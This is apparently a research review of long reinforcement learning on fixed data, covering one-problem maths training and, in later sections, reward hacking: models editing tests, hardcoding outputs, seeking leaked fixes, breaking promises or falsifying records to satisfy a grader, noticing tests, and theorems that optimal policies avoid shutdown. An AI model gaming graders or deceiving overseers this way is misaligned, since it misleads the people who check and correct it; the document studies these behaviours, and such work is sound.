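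The pressure on a sail is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, so k = 1/256. The problem is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70 miles per hour, but the answer key gives 12.8. The model could nearly solve this before any reinforcement learning. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8 per cent were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3 per cent were 12.8.

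Wang and colleagues then went back to the original model and filled every batch with 128 copies of the problem. The model wrote eight answers per copy, or 1,024 per step. Each step included eight parameter updates, so a run of 2,000 steps made 16,000 updates and produced about two million answers to the same problem.

The best-known result came from training on a different problem, about a circle, which raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on the sail problem gave a score of 72.8 per cent at step 1,540 and a peak of 74.0 per cent at step 1,860. The table shows how the results changed during this training, in per cent. The last column is the share of test answers that put the final result in a box, as instructed.

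| Step | MATH500 accuracy | Answers with a box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 59.6 |
| 20 | 53.8 | 83.6 |
| 60 | 69.8 | 97.4 |
| 500 | 70.4 | 96.6 |
| 1,300 | 72.2 | 96.6 |
| 1,860 | 74.0 | 94.2 |

Almost nine tenths of the gain came in the first 60 steps. Accuracy on the training problem levelled off near 100 per cent before step 100, but average accuracy on six maths tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, the test average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization.

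The late gains are less certain than the early ones. The researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same six tests, which favours versions that scored well by chance. The circle model finished with an average of 35.7 per cent, so it must have averaged about 25.8 per cent at step 500. The sail model scored higher than that with a reward for format alone, so part of the circle model's late improvement may come from correcting its format late.

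After about 1,400 steps, the model's answers to the sail problem started to become incoherent. By step 1,860, they mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the meaningless text did not reduce it, and the entropy bonus encouraged such text. The network had learned this odd response to one prompt but kept a general way of answering others. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and on one of them it tried a new and sensible method.

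By contrast, *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that after more typical training, a model's answers to the problems it trained on become unusually similar, enough to identify those problems by sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ.

### A signal from rare mistakes

Wang and colleagues argue that the late improvement after a perfect fit has a different cause from grokking, which it resembles. Training with only the policy gradient, the part of the objective that uses the advantages, raised MATH500 accuracy to 71.8 per cent. Adding weight decay gave 71.4 per cent. Training with weight decay and the drift penalty but no policy gradient gave 39.0 per cent, about the same as no training.

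This is a weak test of weight decay, because the researchers used very little of it. At their settings, decay applied directly to the weights would shrink them by only about 0.016 per cent over 16,000 updates. The timing is better evidence, because the model improved on new problems while it was still learning the training problem, without grokking's long delay.

The training signal late in the run seems to come from occasional mistakes. At 99 per cent accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups in a step still contain a wrong answer, which gets a large negative advantage. The entropy bonus keeps the model making such mistakes. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling answers more randomly during training added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the known problem acts as a check on exploration, since the update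 penalizes any new way of answering that gets it wrong, but they have not tested this directly.

Another way to get a training signal from a mastered problem is to start the model partway through a wrong answer, so that it has to recover. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems a model almost always solved gave negligible improvement. Starting partway through the model's rare wrong answers made the same problems useful for training again.

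### What the model learned from it

Several simpler treatments of the same model reproduce much of the gain. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Treatment | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem and a solution placed in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus alone for 20 steps, no reward | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail problem, reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4 | 29.2 |
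| "Calculate the cube root of 2,048", reward for the right answer | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Sail problem, reward for the right answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| All 1,209 problems, reward for the right answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The format reward, given for any final answer that the checking program could read, right or wrong, produced two thirds of the average gain. The model was learning more than to draw boxes around answers it already had. When a second language model looked for correct answers anywhere in the text, it found the starting model right 35.8 per cent of the time, almost the same as the official score. The starting model often failed to finish. About 40 per cent of its MATH500 answers ended in repetition, compared with about 2 per cent for a Llama model. Learning to finish also explained much of the benefit when other models trained repeatedly on worked solutions.

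The entropy bonus worked without any reward, but only briefly. With more steps the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise treats entropy as a way to stabilize training, not a substitute for a real reward.

Putting an example in the prompt is an especially useful comparison because it changes no parameters. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who checked the scores in several reinforcement learning papers against official ones, argue that training should at least beat prompting of this kind. Training clearly did so for the small model. The 7-billion-parameter version could get most of the same gain from one example in the prompt. Its average rose from 22.4 to 37.4 per cent with the sail problem in the prompt, and to 40.2 per cent after training on that problem.

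The reward still mattered. Changing the answer key from 12.8 to the more accurate 12.7 only moved the best MATH500 score from 74.8 to 73.4 per cent. A key of 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, lowered the score to 57.0. A huge number that the model never guessed gave 64.4, about the same as the entropy bonus alone. A wrong key that the model sometimes gives is worse than one it never gives, because the updates reinforce bad solutions.

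Rewarding correct answers to the full sail problem raised the average score by 5.8 points more than rewarding format alone, while using just the cube root calculation added less than one point. The full problem has several steps, which may give the model more ways to vary its reasoning. Late in training, the model also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on test problems. These results suggest some improvement in how the model works through problems, but training on one question whose answer it nearly knew can hardly have taught it the mathematics needed for hundreds of others.

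### Gains from random rewards

A stronger objection comes from training with rewards that are unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of problems for 300 steps and changed only the reward rule. The model's starting accuracy on the same test, MATH-500, was 49.4 per cent.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
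| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The right answer, one training problem only | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. In 65 per cent of its answers it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90 per cent. Forcing the model to begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4 per cent without training. The same statement lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8 to 8.2 per cent.

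Random rewards should have no systematic effect, since the advantages average to zero for every kind of answer. Shao and colleagues attribute the observed effect to clipping, a limit on how far the updates can move a token's probability after each round of sampling. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a positive reward stops pushing a token upward once its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Runs without clipping showed no consistent benefit, and some got better or worse by chance.

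Other researchers dispute this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, they found the clipping bias too small to matter and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model. A third explanation is that the test questions were in the training text. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with only 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without such overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

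Contamination also weakens the one-problem result, which relied on the same model family and many of the same tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination of 2025 is a cleaner test, because its 30 questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that examination from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent, a gain of less than one question. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 8.3 per cent. On the 2024 examination, which is more likely to have leaked into the training data, training on the sail problem raised accuracy from 6.7 to 15.4 per cent.

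The starting scores may also understate the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format, the standard text placed around a question, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' accuracy. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be the model recovering from an unsuitable format.

Contamination can't explain everything, because random rewards can also work on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 2 prompts in which random tokens replaced the question, leaving only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23 per cent. So a prompt can bring out an ability the model already has without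 containing a maths problem, although the best run is weak evidence of what usually happens.

### Reusing a larger set of problems

Developers usually train on thousands of problems and need to know how often they can repeat each one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training fixed and divided it among fewer and fewer maths problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 uses the models overfitted and did worse on held-out problems.

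Training on the sail problem used 256,000 copies of it, but this need not conflict with Tan and colleagues' results. They compared repeated problems with fresh ones, while the large gain from the sail problem is measured against the model before training, which often failed to finish its answers. The sail problem nearly matched a run on 1,209 problems, but that run had also used each problem about 165 times by its best point, so it doesn't show how fresh data would compare. Wang and colleagues also trained on 7,500 problems, using each about 34 times, and got an only slightly higher average of 36.7 per cent.

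Training on more problems gave better results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already trained on long worked solutions. Its average score started at 37.4 per cent and rose to 44.3 per cent when it trained on one problem, or 49.1 per cent when it trained on the 1,209 problems. The run on one problem got worse after about 100 steps, whereas runs on four or sixteen problems kept improving for longer.

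Even a large fixed set of problems eventually stops improving a model. *RLVE* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Training on newly generated problems then improved it.

A rising training reward doesn't guarantee that the model is learning the intended skill. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets its specification. The reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly because the models exploited weak specifications. On a cleaned-up set of tasks, with several attempts per task and feedback from the checker, the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

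Theory also puts the weight on different problems, because extra answers to the same one add little evidence. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a counterpart of the earlier bound for functions with short descriptions. With m training problems and n sampled answers to each, the expected reward on new problems is at least the average training reward minus

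(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the change in the parameters and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Suppose C is 100 and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 problems and very many answers to each, the subtracted term is about 0.06. With one problem it is about 6.4, far more than the largest possible reward of 1, and even a one-bit change in the parameters would leave it above 1, however many answers the model wrote. Good results after training on one problem must therefore owe something to the model or the training method that this bound does not capture.

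### What the starting model brings

The starting model is the best-supported explanation. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem training on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models and mostly failed on Llama and OLMo. In the original experiments, one-problem training raised a Llama model's average score only from 17.5 to 19.0 per cent, though training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8.

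A model's current accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will improve with reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues found two saved copies of OLMo 2 that each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. When they trained both with rewards for right answers, the best run from one copy reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent.

Another experiment compared two copies of the model, both trained on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of a more selective mixture that included task-focused text. When the answers came from the earlier copy, that copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5, over 16 runs each. When the answers came from the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Both copies had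 the same training data in each comparison, so the difference must come from what they had already learned.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran a similar experiment with eight randomly chosen problems instead of one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1 per cent of its highest training reward, and its MATH500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Further training added at most 1.5 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama, so the late gains from training on the sail problem may depend on that experiment's settings.

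Llama learned the training problems faster because it memorized answers. Another language model rated the reasoning behind many of its correct answers as not supporting them. Llama also fitted incorrect answer keys almost as easily as correct ones. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain why it generalized worse.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a base Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with full reasoning written out, before starting reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on eight problems substantially improved the model's performance on new ones. There was no substantial improvement when the same 43,500 problems came with final solutions but no reasoning. A model's earlier training therefore largely determines whether it learns anything beyond the answers from repeating a few problems,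 or even one.

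## Language models trained for long against an automatic grader

The grader for the sail problem only compared numbers, so the model had to produce the number in the answer key. Graders for programming tasks are easier to exploit. They usually run tests on the model's program, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests or writing the expected outputs into its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cheating that passes the tests gets the same reward as a real solution, so continued training can teach a model to cheat.

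The model may learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, that involves no reasoning about reward. Or it may learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the general habit from an unfinished version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in it described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

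The general habit is called reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full study by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model doesn't have to cheat. If it believes the grader rewards honest work, it does honest work and acts just like a model that follows its developers' intentions. Reward can't separate the two, just as it couldn't separate running right from seeking the coin in CoinRun.

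### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

One way to tell them apart is to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to change those beliefs, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

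Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks that presented a false claim as fact, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

Changing a model's beliefs about one party at a time gave ambiguous results. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might follow the grader only because it assumes that users want the same thing.

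The researchers therefore set the grader, G, against another party, D. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which G prefers some feature f and D prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies is

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. If 90 per cent of the first copy's programs have it and 30 per cent of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other party. A gap of zero can mean that neither party matters or that both matter equally.

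A rate that is already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much, so the researchers averaged differences in log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), where R is the rate. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 98 per cent counts as 1.69, and one from 46 to 54 per cent counts as 0.32.

They chose three Python coding choices with no right answer: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs. The other parties were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law, included as a control that should matter little. For each copy, they used about 9,200 documents totaling 20 million tokens.

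To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users on average. The original model had also favored the grader, and training moved the gap toward users without reversing it. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute level, because a bias in the documents could shift the level but would affect a model equally before and after training.

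### Models trained to cheat

For a harder test, Højmark and colleagues used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with flawed graders, and both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for the list-building feature was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

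The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would not be expected to change how it builds lists, so the result for gpt-oss-120b is good evidence of a broader habit. The smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret. It may be smaller because the documents described OpenAI's graders and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company, or because Kimi K2.5 absorbed the training less strongly, as Redwood's researchers had judged.

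The comparison does not show how much of the change came from cheating. The original models had not gone through Redwood's training, so reinforcement learning on code might have widened the gap even with a sound grader. Finding out would require training another copy on the same tasks with the grader's flaw fixed.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues also measured the gap in a large commercial training run. They took four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from the part of o3's reinforcement learning meant to raise its capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

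On average, the gap rose from the earliest to the latest checkpoint whether the grader was paired with users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to what they read about anyone's preferences. The researchers also considered whether the later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

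The rise was clear for every opponent on short Python tasks and on a task that involved a promise. On two other sets, one of practical programming exercises and one combining coding with moral dilemmas, the gap grew against some opponents, but against others the change was uncertain or the gap shrank slightly. Those settings may trigger recall of the documents less often, or they may encourage less reward-seeking.

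In March 2026, OpenAI described a related change in the same run. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The model also reasoned more often about grading and oversight in general, even in a task where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. But the rate of successful cheating that OpenAI observed in the training environments stayed very low. A model can therefore reason more and more about its grader without often earning reward by cheating, although some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

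### Promises kept and broken

A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. The test was a coding task that the model could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model made the promise and then used the tool.

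| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so learning this did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task done. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent.

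In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it gave up. It made the promise and used the tool. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. They found the same pattern in a second task, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified safety records. The gap between the two beliefs was small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

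The o3 that OpenAI released differs from these checkpoints. In an earlier version of the record-falsifying task, without invented documents, OpenAI found that the rate of dishonest actions fell from 95.2 per cent at the end of capability training to 0.7 per cent in the released model. Written reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

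The evidence for growth comes from a single run, with four checkpoints for coding style and two for honesty. The researchers trained each fine-tuned copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the rates differed by at most 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 78 points. They also report that Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited as training continued. Because of this, o3 looks less like an isolated case, though Anthropic did not measure the grader gap.

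Højmark and colleagues don't say how often the o3 run repeated its tasks. The result is therefore about more training, possibly on many new tasks, rather than about repeating a fixed set.

### Cheating that takes a new form

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models for five epochs on a fixed set of 4,000 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It could write to both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test that checked the solution, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or making the test accept anything. The researchers could tell which it had done by checking the expression against the original puzzle.

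Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning drove the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B above 80 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

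When the researchers removed the cheats from the solutions and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, the model hardly cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. The puzzles, the flawed test and the amount of reinforcement learning were the same. As with training on one maths problem, what the model learned from repetition depended on its earlier training.

Khalifa and colleagues next tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each model could see up to three of a problem's tests. Another language model looked for solutions that copied answers from these tests or returned fixed values to pass them. The table shows the percentage of such solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

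| Model | Starting point | Before | After reinforcement learning on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original model | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | 3 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | After fine-tuning on solutions | 3 | 17 |

On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by disabling the test, but the cheating on HumanEval consisted of copying expected answers into the program. A memorized routine for disabling tests would not produce copied answers, so the models seem to have learned something more general about passing tests without solving problems.

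Some of the rise may have other causes, since fine-tuning on solutions also raised the rates. The best check comes from runs that cut Qwen2.5-7B's reward whenever it cheated on a puzzle. With larger penalties, its cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to 15 per cent. So rewarded cheating on the puzzles accounts for much of the transfer, though the puzzles and HumanEval are both short coding problems with tests.

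Transfer to other kinds of work seems weaker. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight situations where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent could raise its ratings by sending the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones.

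The rate of such behaviour rose by 32 to 170 per cent, depending on the pair. On average it rose by 301 per cent in coding tasks but only 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the untrained models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to exploit it. The comparison has only two points per pair, so it doesn't show whether the rate would keep rising with more training.

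### A fix that is no longer there

A model can also learn to find answers through flaws in its training environment, much as Atari agents learned to exploit emulator bugs. Developers often build coding tasks by restoring a real software project to its state before a bug was fixed. If they do this carelessly, the later fix remains in the project's stored history, and a model can copy it.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the fixes and blocking internet access. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still looked for the answer on some tasks, mostly the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had one flagged action, which Gui considered ordinary engineering.

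Gui interprets this as a shortcut that the models learned in environments that did leak the answer. This is plausible, but Gui did not train any models or have access to the tested models' training data. A model could also have learned from ordinary text that public projects publish their fixes.

Even if training did cause the searches, they could come from a habit or from a goal. A habit, or lookup-like policy, would explain looking in a place that used to hold the answer. But when the first search failed, models often searched less obvious places, including parts of the computer outside the project. This looks more like pursuing a goal, unless training had rewarded each of these searches separately.

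### Long runs with little cheating

Reinforcement learning with a flawed grader does not reliably teach a model to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried to induce cheating in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Across many variations in training, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of its rise came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed incomplete tests.

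A second experiment showed that models with a similar ability to find exploits can differ in how often they use them unprompted. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

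Qwen3-8B did learn to cheat in Countdown-Code, but only after it had seen examples of cheating. Every Countdown-Code puzzle also allowed the same exploits, while EleutherAI spread 26 kinds of exploit across its problems. A model that happens to find a cheat in Countdown-Code can use it again immediately, which may explain part of the difference in results.

When models do learn to cheat, the number of steps it takes varies widely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on a fixed pool of fewer than 1,000 programming problems. It defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers were cheats. A model that cheated more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each, the learning rate and chance.

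The mix of problems matters because GRPO's advantage formula reinforces a cheat more strongly when few honest attempts pass. If a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and only one passes, by cheating, the advantage of that attempt is 3.87. If eight honest attempts also pass, as might happen on an easier problem, the cheat's advantage is only 0.88. Starting with easy problems tended to bring cheating on earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, with fewer honest successes to reduce the advantage of cheating.

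More attempts per problem also make a rare cheat easier to discover. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a cheat, at least one appears in 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 and in 6.2 per cent of groups of 64. In the experiments, more attempts could make cheating start earlier. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose four orderings of the same problems, which delayed the start of cheating by 97 per cent on average compared with four standard orderings.

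The most direct test of longer training on a fixed set found no statistically significant change in cheating rates. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended runs on 992 relatively easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps. With 16 problems per step, this raised the number of passes through the set from about 6 to 13. Cheating rates were nearly identical at both points.

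This counts against the idea that cheating must keep growing as long as the grader has a flaw. But 13 passes are few compared with the thousands that some networks needed to switch from one solution to another. Wong and colleagues also measured how often models cheated, not how much their behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader. In the o3 run, that dependence grew while observed cheating in training stayed rare, so a flat cheating rate does not rule out growing reward-seeking. Measuring the grader gap at 400 and 800 steps of such a run would directly test whether reward-seeking grows.

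## Lookup table or goal: what the arguments establish

AI safety researchers have also tried to work out by argument what very long training produces. Some expect a lookup table, some expect a general search procedure or a model that pursues reward, and others think training does not determine the outcome. Most of them were considering large-scale, varied training, so each argument has a premise that may fail when training keeps repeating the same data.

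### Optimal play as a cheat sheet

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, used to study the best possible policies in small, fully known environments. He proved that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. To see why, suppose an agent can shut down or stay on and choose among nine other final states. If the rewards of all ten states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutting down has a one in ten chance of being best.

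Richard Ngo objected that such results concern the wrong thing. The optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. In a simple environment, it can be a table that lists the best action for every state, but Ngo calls such a table "a cheat sheet" and denies that it amounts to skill. Such a table resembles skill only in very simple cases.

Ngo compared this use of optimal policies with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine. Blockhead stores every sensible conversation up to some length and replies by looking up the conversation so far. It would seem intelligent to anyone who talked to it, and Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, so nobody could build the table even if only a tiny share of those sequences made sense. Ngo thinks that we can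 learn little about real intelligence from such a machine, and that optimal policies are just as far removed from trained agents.

Turner replied that developers do use algorithms with proofs of convergence to the optimal policy, though he admitted that the proofs cover tabular methods, which nobody uses for serious work. If a safety plan would fail at the optimum, its designers should be able to explain why training will stop before reaching it. Considering optimal play also helps rule out some outcomes. For example, nobody can predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but he certainly won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves.

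Turner later gave up this defence. He wrote that Ngo had been right to call the study of optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring this criticism had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks his theorems are relevant to agents that plan toward an internal goal, but not to what training on a reward function produces.

Training can reach the optimum in a small fixed environment, so part of Ngo's objection does not apply there. The remaining claim, that unlimited training ends in a lookup table, requires the learner to try everything often enough and to store each answer separately. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes the first condition and builds in the second by defining the learner as a table. The Brute, which memorized sequences of button presses in Atari games, is the clearest case of a high score without skill.

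A network can get the same training score without becoming a lookup table, as the networks that learned modular addition did. Ngo's argument is therefore a good reason not to infer skill from optimal training performance, but it doesn't show that training will produce a table.

### Search as a way to cover many cases

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that varied environments push training the other way, toward learned algorithms that search. They call a learned algorithm that does its own optimization a mesa-optimizer. An example would be a network that compares possible plans before it acts.

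Their toy model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. There are N kinds of episode, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every episode. It spends the rest on tuning the policy directly, and has to divide that among the N kinds. Each episode then gets

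x + (P − f(x))/N

bits. As N grows, the tuning term shrinks but the search term doesn't, because a search procedure can concentrate on whichever episode it is in.

Hubinger and colleagues use the model to show what happens as environments become more diverse, but it also covers the case where N stays fixed and training continues. If f(x) = x², for example, the best x is N/2, or √P if training can't yet reach N/2.

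| Kinds of episode (N) | Total bits (P) | Bits from search, per episode | Bits from tuning, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 99,997.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰ | 5,000 | 997,500 |

With ten kinds of episode, search hardly matters, however long training lasts. With 10,000, it is best to put everything into search in a short run, but in a long enough run most of the bits come from tuning. In general, once P is large, the best x satisfies f′(x) = N and no longer depends on P, while tuning keeps growing. No finite episode needs unlimited tuning, so unlimited steps on a fixed list would eventually make search unnecessary. On this model, the argument for search holds only when there are too few training steps for the number of cases.

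They also have an argument from compression, which doesn't weaken with more training steps. Suppose a model trains on a single maze in which the right path passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each. Storing the turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, whereas a program that can solve any maze may fit in a few hundred bytes. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could find the general program even though it sees only one maze. With 100 junctions, the table of turns takes only 13 bytes, which is shorter than the program.

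Results on modular addition support this, since networks kept the rule only while it needed smaller parameters than the stored answers. So for a small fixed set, the number of episodes matters less than whether the training method favors some procedure over the list of answers, for example because the procedure needs smaller parameters.

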